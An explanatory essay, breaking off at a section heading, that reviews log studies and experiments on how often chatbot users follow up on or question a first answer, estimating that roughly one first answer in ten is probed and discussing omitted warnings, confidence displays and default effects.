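Many chatbots now end an answer by offering to do more, which makes a second message easier to send. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, studied such offers among healthcare professionals who used a chatbot to query a database of patient records. The chatbot made 249 suggestions for a next question. The researchers excluded 66 that came in the last answer of a session, and users took up 60 of the remaining 183 (32.8%).

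Excluding the 66 who left makes sense for judging whether the suggestions were relevant, because a session can end for many reasons. But an estimate of how often a suggestion leads to another message should include them, which gives 60 of 249, or 24%.

Users responded very differently when the chatbot asked them to clarify what they meant. They answered 46 of 48 such requests, and the other two came at the end of a session. These users were clinicians in a study who wanted to complete a query, so the rate would probably be lower among the public. But the difference is large, and users will probably mention a medicine such as warfarin more often if a chatbot asks "Do you take any other medicines?" before giving a dose than if it gives the dose and then offers to check for interactions.

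Users seem to follow a chatbot's suggestions more often in everyday use. In the donated chat histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, the model made a suggestion that the user followed in 18.3% of turns and one that the user ignored in 24.6%. Users therefore followed suggestions in about 43% of the turns that contained them. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, and suggestions became much more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Some of that rise could reflect longer conversations, which give users more chances to follow a suggestion.

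The continuation rate depends partly on how a company designs its chatbot. A figure from 2023 may be too low for a chatbot that ends every answer with an offer of more help, but the extra messages may not be probing questions.

### What Google and OpenAI have published

AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search, has passed a billion monthly users worldwide, according to Mohan (2026) in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* reports that follow-up queries there have grown by more than 40% a month on average in the United States. This growth rate doesn't show how often people send a second message.

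This is a growth rate, so it doesn't measure how common follow-ups are. Two services might each handle 1,000 queries a month, with 50 follow-ups on the first and 500 on the second. If those numbers rise to 70 and 700 the next month, follow-ups have grown by 40% on both services but are still ten times as common on the second.

The 40% monthly growth in follow-ups doesn't show that they are becoming a larger share of queries. Google also reports that total AI Mode queries have more than doubled every quarter. If they had exactly doubled, that would be growth of 26% a month, and the share of follow-ups would be rising. But total queries could also have grown 40% a month, which would multiply them by about 2.7 each quarter, and then the share of follow-ups wouldn't have changed.

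The first few months after a launch, when the numbers are small and grow quickly, can also strongly affect an average monthly rate. Google counts any later query in the same thread as a follow-up, so it would count the birthday message for the woman's sister.

OpenAI's best-known figures also don't show how often people send a second message. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user each week, which could mean 26 conversations with one message each or one conversation with 26. Either company could answer the question from its logs by publishing the share of conversations with only one user message, preferably with health questions counted separately.

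## When people write back, are they checking the answer?

A second message can express doubt, say thanks or ask for something unrelated, and counting turns doesn't distinguish between these uses. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 answer-reply pairs from 98,007 WildChat and ShareChat conversations. The model labelled each reply as accepting, checking or challenging, or as "not qualifying" if the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with one. A bare "ok" could also get this last label because it is too ambiguous to interpret.

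About three-quarters of the replies responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat), and the rest carried on without visibly questioning it.

The supplement gives separate rates for checking and challenging, according to what the user did one reply earlier.

| Previous reply | Next reply accepts | Checks | Challenges | Doesn't qualify |
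|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checked | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenged | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |
| Didn't qualify | 39.9% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 44.2% |

These rates imply a stable long-run mix of replies, in which about 40% of the questioning replies are checks and 60% are challenges. Applying that split to the observed scrutiny rate of 28.7% gives roughly 12% of qualifying replies that check the answer and 17% that challenge it. This is only an estimate, but the long-run mix has a total scrutiny rate of 30.5%, close to the observed rate.

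Challenging an answer is a broader category than requesting evidence or confirmation. It covers any reply that proposes a specific alternative, so someone who answers a suggested trip to Porto with "I'd rather go to Lisbon" might count as a challenger. Requests for evidence or confirmation are the clearest form of doubt, but they make up the smaller part of the total.

### A few argumentative conversations

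Scrutiny varies widely between conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of 70.63% or more. If those conversations were about as long as the others, they contained roughly a quarter of all the checks and challenges. Of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 14.0% were high-scrutiny, compared with 12.4% of those that opened with a request for information and 5.2% of those about writing.

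In the table, a user who has just challenged an answer is more than three times as likely to challenge the next one as a user who has just accepted one, mostly because conversations differ in how often users challenge answers. Across the whole sample, a reply was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the answer if the previous qualifying reply had done so. When Biswas and Lin compared replies only within the same conversation, the difference was close to zero for conversations with at least five qualifying replies and 3.9 points for those with at least ten. An average over replies doesn't show these large differences between conversations.

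The wording of an answer barely predicts whether the user will question it. Biswas and Lin tried to predict replies from features such as links, hedges and appeals to experts, and scored 0.551 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Refusals had the clearest effect. After a refusal, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.83 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.09 times as high. For expressions of uncertainty, the same figures were only 1.10 and 1.04. Anyone can see that a refusal is a failure, but the first ibuprofen answer contains no failure that visible.

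### How far to trust the labels

One person coded messages without seeing the classifier's labels, and agreed with 92% of its challenging labels, 89% of its checking labels and 81% of its accepting labels. These figures measure precision, the share of each type of label that is right. Biswas and Lin didn't measure recall, the share of real checks and challenges that the classifier found, and no second person coded the same messages.

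The 81% is the most worrying figure because accepting is by far the largest group. If 19% of the accepting labels are wrong, about 13.5% of all qualifying replies are mislabeled as accepting. If all of those were really checks or challenges, the true scrutiny rate would be about 42%. If instead the only errors were among the replies labeled as checks or challenges, the rate would be about 26%. The published 28.7% is therefore nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

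The rate of scrutiny in WildChat also varied by model, from 20.1% for one version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. An average over several years may therefore understate how often people question current chatbots. The higher rate doesn't mean that the newer model gave worse answers, since the users and their tasks may have changed too.

The probing rate *p* concerns only harmful first answers, so none of these rates measures it. Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were right, so their rate includes replies to both good and bad answers.

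### What the other replies do

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. New requests made up 40.4% of these messages, retries with feedback 26.5%, and opening messages 27.1%, so the first two shares are higher among later messages.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of later messages |
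|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% | – |
| New request | 40.4% | 55% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% | 36% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% | 7% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% | 2% |

So more than half of the later messages asked for something new. The proportion must be even higher early in a conversation, because 83% of messages after the fifth turn were retries with feedback. The first answer is the least likely to get a correction or a request to try again.

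Neither category matches probing exactly. New requests include substantial rewordings of the original request, so some of these users were still trying to meet the same need. Retries with feedback include messages that only add a detail or refine the prompt, such as "I'm on warfarin, by the way" or "make it rhyme".

The mix is different in ThoughtTrace, where paid participants worked on tasks they chose. Jin and colleagues found that 57.0% of all user messages extended or built on the earlier task, and only 2.9% retried or revised it. Without the opening messages, these shares become 76% and 4%. The models in ThoughtTrace were mostly newer than those in WildChat and may have needed less correcting, but the two teams also defined extending and retrying differently. Both sets of figures are consistent with the view that most second messages move the work forward.

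Web search through a chatbot looks similar. Kim, Choi and colleagues classified 2,061 exchanges from Cue:, a conversational search engine run by the South Korean company Naver. The most common reason for a follow-up was to explore the topic further, followed by narrowing the question down, understanding the answer and clarifying the original query. Verifying the information was a separate category and ranked below these four.

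The data also contain some evidence that people react to bad answers. Trained evaluators gave lower ratings to answers that drew a clarified query or a direct reaction than to the rest. Answers that drew a direct reaction scored especially low on credibility. But the sample left out answers that got no reply, so we can't tell how many people read a poor answer and left. The classifier also identified users' reasons correctly only about 74% of the time.

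Purchases are a useful case because a bad recommendation costs the user money. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines 67 episodes in which someone asked a chatbot for help buying something, most often a hotel stay. In 49 of them (73%), the user sent no further message about that purchase. In five of those 49, the conversation continued on another subject, so simply counting turns would have given 23 follow-ups instead of 18.

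The 18 users who followed up mostly asked for more options, prices or cancellation terms. Only one rejected a suggestion, because it was too expensive and too far away. The sample came from the database of Aiso, a company that sells brands information about how they appear in AI answers. The sample wasn't random, an AI assistant labeled it, and no human checked the labels, so the proportions could be very different for purchases in general.

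People also keep doubts to themselves. The participants in ThoughtTrace wrote down their private reactions to the answers during their conversations. Jin and colleagues extracted 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction from these notes but only 450 from the messages in the same conversations. Some people whom Biswas and Lin count as accepting an answer must therefore have disliked or doubted it. Someone who silently doubts an answer may be safer than someone who believes it, since she may not act on it. But because she doesn't ask a follow-up question, a test that supplies one still credits the model with a correction she never sees.

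### Why 85.7% is compatible with all this

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports that 85.7% of 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, showed "iteration and refinement", meaning that the user built on earlier exchanges instead of taking the first response and moving to a new task. This does not prove that nearly everyone follows up, although it seems to contradict the figures above.

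But Anthropic sampled only conversations with several back-and-forths, which left out people who stopped after one answer. If 41 of every 100 conversations continue, as in WildChat, and all 41 are long enough to be included, then 85.7% of them showing iteration is 35 of the original 100. The true share for Claude could be higher or lower, depending on how many of its conversations go past the first answer.

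Users who iterate may not be checking the answer. A woman who asks for her ibuprofen dose as a list for the fridge has refined the answer without questioning it. But Anthropic found that users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Both are forms of probing, and they seem to go with longer conversations.

When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Anthropic suggests that people may trust work that looks complete, but that they may also test it outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

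### About one first answer in ten

Users question roughly one first answer in ten, according to an estimate from two WildChat figures. About 41% of conversations continue, and 25.2% of qualifying replies check or challenge the answer. Multiplying the two gives 10.3%.

The 10.3% estimate assumes that every reply qualifies, but only 66.5% of WildChat replies did. If the rest failed to qualify because the answer contained nothing to check, 10.3% is the right figure for answers that contained something to check. If they failed because the user ignored a checkable claim, the figure falls to 0.41 × 0.665 × 0.252, or 6.9%. The true figure is presumably between 7% and 10%. Allowing for the classifier's possible errors widens the range to about 6% to 16%.

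The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- People are as likely to continue after a checkable answer as after any other. WildChat is mostly writing requests, so the 41% may be too high for factual questions.
- Users question the first answer as often as later ones. Biswas and Lin found a fairly flat rate over the course of longer conversations, but conversations with only two turns may differ.
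- The two samples are alike. The 41% comes from the first WildChat release in all languages, while the 25.2% comes from English conversations by American users in the larger release.
- Nobody checks elsewhere, for instance with a pharmacist. The estimate covers only questions put to the chatbot.
- Harmful answers get the same treatment as harmless ones. The estimate can stand in for *p* only if this holds, and there is little reason to expect it to hold exactly.

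Hand-labelled data from another collection give a similar result. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 pieces of feedback on the model's answers, in 77 of the conversations. Users repeated or reworded the request in 37 cases, pointed out an error in 31, asked for clarification in 24, and gave positive feedback in nine.

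The errors and requests for clarification are the closest to probing. The researchers' definition of clarification covers detail that the user expected in the answer but didn't find, which would fit the question about other tablets better than Biswas and Lin's categories do. There were 55 such cases, so at most 25% of the 223 conversations contained one. Only a third of all LMSYS conversations continue past the first answer, so the share of all conversations is at most about 8%. One of the researchers labelled the conversations, and a second annotator's agreement on a subset was moderate to good. It is encouraging that the two estimates agree, though both come from free research websites.

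The rate is higher in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that people chose to publish. If about 51% of those conversations continue, the same calculation with ShareChat's rates gives 12% to 15%.

### When the fault is visible

People who use AI to write software push back far more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These users were open-source developers who had agreed to log their sessions publicly, so they were probably more expert than most. They could also notice mistakes more easily than the woman with the sore back, because broken code often produces an error message.

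Pushback may help less with faults in code that are harder to see. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. Yet users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents' work may have suited users better in these sessions, or that users may have examined it less.

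*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of agent tasks in about 16,000 sessions, a quarter of them from SWE-chat and half from a company's own logs. A keyword search found explicit user corrections in 38.7% of sessions with several user messages and 2.0% of sessions with one, which works out to about 30% of all sessions. Even this rate isn't comparable with the chatbot estimate, because the sessions with several messages averaged 26 user messages, which gave users many chances to object.

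Lv and colleagues sorted roughly 12,000 user corrections by type. About 7,000 concerned lost context, and only 316 concerned made-up content. Invented facts may have been rarer, but they may also have been harder to notice, since users know what they told the agent earlier but may not know whether a fact it supplied is true.

Novices seem to check much less. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes people with little charting experience who used ChatGPT to make charts. The researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data, and participants rated their intention to verify at 2.93 out of 5. Several thought they could trust ChatGPT because it had followed their instructions.

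### Do people follow up more when an answer fails?

The one-in-ten estimate would be badly misleading if people usually left after good answers and stayed to argue with bad ones, and there is direct evidence that something like this happens. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked American college students to submit their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, with a note on what they wanted and whether they got it. The final sample had 194 conversations from 25 students.

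Of these conversations, 61.5% included a follow-up. Students reported a failure in 30.0% of the conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without. For the question here, the figures need turning round, because what matters is how often a failed conversation had a follow-up. Bayes' rule gives this as

P(follow-up | failure) = (0.300 × 0.615) / (0.300 × 0.615 + 0.120 × 0.385) ≈ 0.80.

The same numbers are easier to follow per 1,000 conversations.

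| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a follow-up | 185 | 430 | 615 |
| Without a follow-up | 46 | 339 | 385 |
| Total | 231 | 769 | 1,000 |
| Share with a follow-up | 80% | 56% | 61.5% |

About 80% of failed conversations had a follow-up, compared with 56% of successful ones. If this held for harmful first answers, most people who received one would write back, and a test with a second message would resemble real use more closely than one without. Not everyone who wrote back would be questioning the answer. If a quarter of them were, *p* would be 20%, and its upper limit would be 80%.

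The students chose which conversations to submit, and Ojewale and colleagues had asked for ones worth reflecting on. A long struggle with code is more memorable than a quick question, so both the 61.5% and the number of failures after follow-ups may be higher than they would be in ordinary use.

The direction of cause is also unclear. A failed first answer can prompt a follow-up, but a conversation can also start well and fail later. Some types of failure also almost require a second message. In ten of the 45 failed conversations, repeated attempts never produced a usable result. In another 15, the model misread the request, and the definition of that category includes the user restating or redirecting the request. About 36 of the 45 failed conversations had follow-ups. If those included all 25 conversations in these two categories, then only about 11 of the other 20 had one. That is about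 55%, almost the same as for successful conversations. The coders may have counted some one-turn conversations as misreadings, in which case the rate for the other failures would be higher.

The study's biggest limit is that Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only when the student's rating or note showed that the goal hadn't been met. They recorded only seven conversations with factual errors and call that number a lower bound, since some students noticed such errors more than others. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation four out of five, while noting that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate.

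The 80% therefore applies to failures that the user recognised, and even among those, one conversation in five had no follow-up. A student whose program won't run knows that something is wrong, but the woman on warfarin has an answer that looks complete, so she would probably report a success.

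## Would users notice that the first answer was bad?

The logs suggest that about nine in ten first answers go unquestioned, but they don't show how many readers believed those answers. Experiments can show this, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can record what each person decides.

Most of these experiments measure acceptance, meaning the share of people whose final decision matches the wrong answer. That doesn't give the probing rate *p* directly, because people can reject a wrong answer without probing it, or probe it and still accept it.

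### When the chatbot is wrong and the search engine isn't

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine, and 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

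On the first four pairs, the two groups did about equally well (95% correct with the AI tool and 92% with search). For one car in the fifth pair, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, only 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using search.

All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and none of them asked about the figure again. The group is too small to show that nobody ever would. If the true rate were 10.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 27 asked again (0.895^27 ≈ 0.05), so the result is barely compatible with the one-in-ten estimate from the logs.

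The wrong figure was also suspicious because it was abnormally small for a large SUV, according to *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same experiment. Yet people rated the AI tool as reliable as the search engine.

The tool couldn't hold a conversation, so participants had to write a new query to ask again, and they earned no bonus for choosing correctly. Both probably discouraged checking. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, which matters much more for how often a tool makes this kind of mistake than for how people react to one.

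A larger study, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, was more favourable to chatbots. Its 1,503 American participants used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks. On theme parks, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. But only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users.

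Both experiments suggest that people check less when they use a chatbot. The harm from this differs between the experiments because it depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose that people who get a wrong answer about an SUV always choose the wrong car. The AI tool then beats search only if it errs on fewer than about 3% of questions (1 − 92.3/95.3). With theme parks, where most Google users chose wrongly, a chatbot can make many more mistakes and still leave people better off on average, although the people who get those wrong answers are no better protected from them.

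### Wrong answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer. One group of 114 had no AI help. The others saw answers, half of them wrong, collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Everyone could search the web.

| | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's plain answer | 88.5% correct | 33.0% correct |
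| No AI | 77.9% correct | 64.7% correct |

Seeing a correct AI answer raised accuracy by about 11 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about 32. An estimated 19% of people who saw an AI answer reported doing their own internet search for a question, compared with 93% of those without AI.

In newer work, people accept fewer wrong answers, but still many. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested 192 Americans on eight hard medical questions, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Again, half of the answers were wrong. Among people who saw answers with no confidence information, about half agreed with the wrong ones and 83% agreed with the right ones.

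The drop from two-thirds to a half may reflect how Villavicencio and colleagues designed their study, rather than people becoming more careful since 2023. They recruited only people with degrees and experience of using chatbots, and they put a Google search panel next to each answer. They suspect that the panel's prominent placement encouraged checking.

The participants had some sense of which answers to doubt. They rated their confidence in the AI at 4.2 out of 5 when it was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. Part of this difference must come from people who looked the answer up and found that it was false. Checking didn't always help. One participant, who reported carefully verifying the answers by web search and being very confident, got half of the questions wrong.

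In both experiments, the researchers paid people to take a test, so participants knew they had to find the right answer. The woman with the sore back has more at stake, but nobody has told her that she still needs to look for the right answer.

### Explanations, links and expressions of doubt

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and explanations seem to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity but presented as coming from a made-up AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

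People accepted 78.2% of wrong answers that had neither an explanation nor links. They accepted 82.8% of those with only an explanation, 68.2% of those with only links, and 76.9% of those with both. These rates are probably higher than normal, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. The wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

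After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied, so the data show whether people ask more often when an answer is wrong. The only similar figures come from a second SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3. Some participants saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. The figures below cover people whose first query asked for the whole comparison.

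| What people saw | Asked again after a right answer | Asked again after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SUVs, plain text | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| SUVs, doubtful numbers in red | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Theta, answer only | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Theta, with explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Theta, with links | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Theta, with explanation and links | 12.7% | 25.6% |

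When the screen showed no links or red numbers, people were no more likely to ask again after a wrong answer than after a correct one. They did ask more often after wrong answers when something on the screen gave them a reason for doubt. In the student conversations, by contrast, 80% of failures had a follow-up, but that figure includes only failures that the student had recognised.

The last row most resembles current chatbots that cite their sources, and it suggests *p* is at most about 26%. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers asked participants each time whether they had another question, and chatbot users can leave without considering that. Some of the participants' questions also may not have been probing.

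Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened a link after a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links.

The same team also watched 16 people answer questions while chatting freely with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the person ended up agreeing with it. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they accepted a right answer (5.97).

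Longer explanations also make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length doesn't make it more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found this when they asked 301 people how likely answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but they judged it better when the wording of an explanation matched the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

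One simple remedy may be for chatbots to say when they're unsure. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, letting answers begin with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. People who saw the first-person version were also less willing to rely on the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid that phrasing.

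Marking low-confidence numbers in red worked even better. On the SUV question where the tool gave a wrong answer, it raised accuracy from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when the tool also marked high-confidence numbers in green. But the researchers had designed that question so that the model would give a wrong answer with low confidence.

Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's real confidence scores, and none of their three displays improved accuracy. One shaded each word by its uncertainty, and agreement with the AI rose from 67.4% to 73.0%. Another showed a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and people became less likely to open links (31.8%, compared with 55.7%) or search the web. Perhaps the diagram made people think someone had already checked the answer. Models often give wrong answers high confidence scores, so displaying those scores will often reassure people about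 answers that are wrong.

### Making people pause

Another approach is to slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to change a meal's ingredients to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed many.

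They also liked these designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. A company would therefore be making all of its users wait for a delay that mostly helps those already inclined to check. A delay alone would do little for the ibuprofen question, because thinking for another 30 seconds about a correct dose doesn't bring warfarin to mind.

### When the user leaves out the important fact

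*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports the largest test of chatbots as medical advisers for the public. Its results suggest that much goes wrong before anyone has an answer to judge. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what condition the patient might have and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would.

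When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

Participants lost information at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the scenario. Then the models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. The models often suggested several conditions, and participants would have had to ask more questions to find out which fitted best.

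The woman on warfarin makes the first of these mistakes. She leaves out an important fact because she doesn't know it's important. The people in the trial had an advantage over her because their scenario listed the details to pass on. But the trial doesn't measure *p*, because the researchers didn't plant wrong answers and count who questioned them.

All three models are now well behind the best available. Newer chatbots may ask for missing details more often, which would protect people who don't know what to mention. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) provides some support for this. Researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions designed to prepare them step by step for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured versions as more comprehensive and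 better suited to the patient's health context. Safety ratings were similarly high for all three versions.

People who used the structured versions also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask their doctor. But they gave these ratings right after the conversation, and someone whose chatbot had missed an interaction between two drugs could feel just as prepared.

### Is a first answer like a default?

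Behavioural research offers an explanation for why people keep an answer that they could easily question. In this research, a default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. (This is a different sense from a model's default behaviour.)

The best-known example is organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries where people must sign up as donors with countries that presume consent unless people object. About 12% of people had consented in Germany, where donors must sign up, compared with more than 99% in Austria, where consent is presumed.

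Germany and Austria differ in other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% who remained donors when they had to opt out and 79% who agreed when they had to choose with no default. The effect on actual donations is much smaller than the gap in consent, since families and hospitals also play a part. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raises donations by about 16%.

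A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, measured in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion turns this into an odds ratio:

exp(0.68 × π / √3) ≈ 3.4

If half of people would choose an option when they have to opt in, on average about 77% would keep it when they have to opt out. The effect varies a lot between studies, and in some the default had no effect or backfired.

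The true average may also be smaller. *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, covered many kinds of nudge and put the average effect at 0.43, with defaults among the strongest. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues adjusted the same data for journals' preference for positive results, the average fell to 0.04. They didn't rule out that particular nudges work, and defaults are among the better candidates.

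Researchers usually give three explanations for default effects, and they apply to chatbot answers to different degrees:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes no work. Typing "are you sure?" takes very little, but working out that the question should be about other tablets takes knowledge that the user may not have.
- **Implied endorsement.** People read a default as a recommendation. A chatbot's answer openly is one, so this explanation should apply even more strongly, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when a default seemed to carry a recommendation.
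- **Reference point.** People treat the default as what they already have and see any change as a possible loss. A user has no answer before she asks, so this probably matters less, although the first dose she reads may become the one she compares others with.

The wrong medical answers that lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0% could have done so through any of the three. An experiment could start to separate them by telling some participants that a coin toss had chosen the answer they saw, which would remove only the endorsement.

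The analogy is limited because many people under an organ-donation default have never thought about the question, whereas a chatbot user chose to ask hers and can check the answer with a pharmacist or a leaflet. Doing nothing also has a different result. It leaves an Austrian registered as a donor, but a woman who doesn't reply to an answer about ibuprofen has only left it unquestioned, and she still has to act on it to come to harm.

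These differences make it easier to reject a first answer than a default, but it is harder in one respect, because people can judge a default by their own wishes. Most know roughly whether they want to donate their organs, but the woman can't work out from her wishes whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Research on defaults therefore makes it plausible that people would fail to send a second message even when it takes very little effort, but its effect sizes can't be used as an estimate of *p*.

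### Faults that users can and can't see

How likely people are to notice a fault depends on what gives it away.

| Fault | What gives it away | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | An error message | Programmers objected in 45.7% of turns with coding agents, for failures of all kinds |
| An answer that contradicts itself | The answer's own text | 69.7% accepted it (Kim and colleagues, 2025) |
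| A false answer that is consistent | An outside source | 83.3% accepted it (Kim and colleagues, 2025); about half did with a search panel beside it (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| A missing warning | Nothing in the answer | Not tested in these experiments |

The contradictions were easy to spot. The wrong answer about Brazil gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. More than two in three people still accepted answers of this kind. Only three of the 12 questions had a wrong answer that contradicted itself, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap between 69.7% and 83.3%. Still, people who miss a contradiction on the screen are probably also bad at noticing that a warning is missing.

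Most of the remedies also fail when an answer leaves something out. Colouring doubtful numbers red doesn't show users what is missing. Fact-checking the ibuprofen answer would only make the woman more confident, because everything in it is true. A link could help if it led to a page that mentions warfarin and she read that far, but most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a link.

People's private complaints fit this pattern. Jin and colleagues sorted their participants' reactions to chatbot answers into five types. Approval made up 72.2%, and the main complaints were that the answer wasn't relevant enough (11.9%), was badly presented (6.4%) or had the wrong scope (6.1%). None of the types was about factual mistakes. People can judge whether an answer suits them much better than they can judge whether it is true or complete.

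The experiments therefore cover false statements far better than omissions. When an answer contained a false statement and looked like ordinary chatbot text, with or without links, between 0% and 28% of people asked again. For a missing warning, *p* is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because the only people who ask are those who always check, already know about the danger, or happen to mention their other medicines.

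Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could recruit people who take blood thinners, show half of them an answer with the warning and half the same answer without it, and let everyone continue the conversation for as long as they liked. They could then ask each person whether they would take the tablets, before telling everyone about the interaction. The share of people who probed after seeing the answer without the warning would be a direct estimate of *p* for a missing warning, and the difference between the groups' decisions would show how much harm the follow-ups had failed to prevent.

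## Does asking again make the answer safer?

Few people ask again, and how much that matters depends on how often asking would correct a harmful answer. Suppose 1,000 people receive a harmful first answer and one in ten of them questions it. If asking corrects the answer 80% of the time, 80 people get a better answer, and another 720 would have got one if they had asked. If asking corrects it only 10% of the time, 10 people get a better answer and another 90 would have, so 900 people would have been left with a harmful answer even if everyone had asked.

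### When the user explains the request

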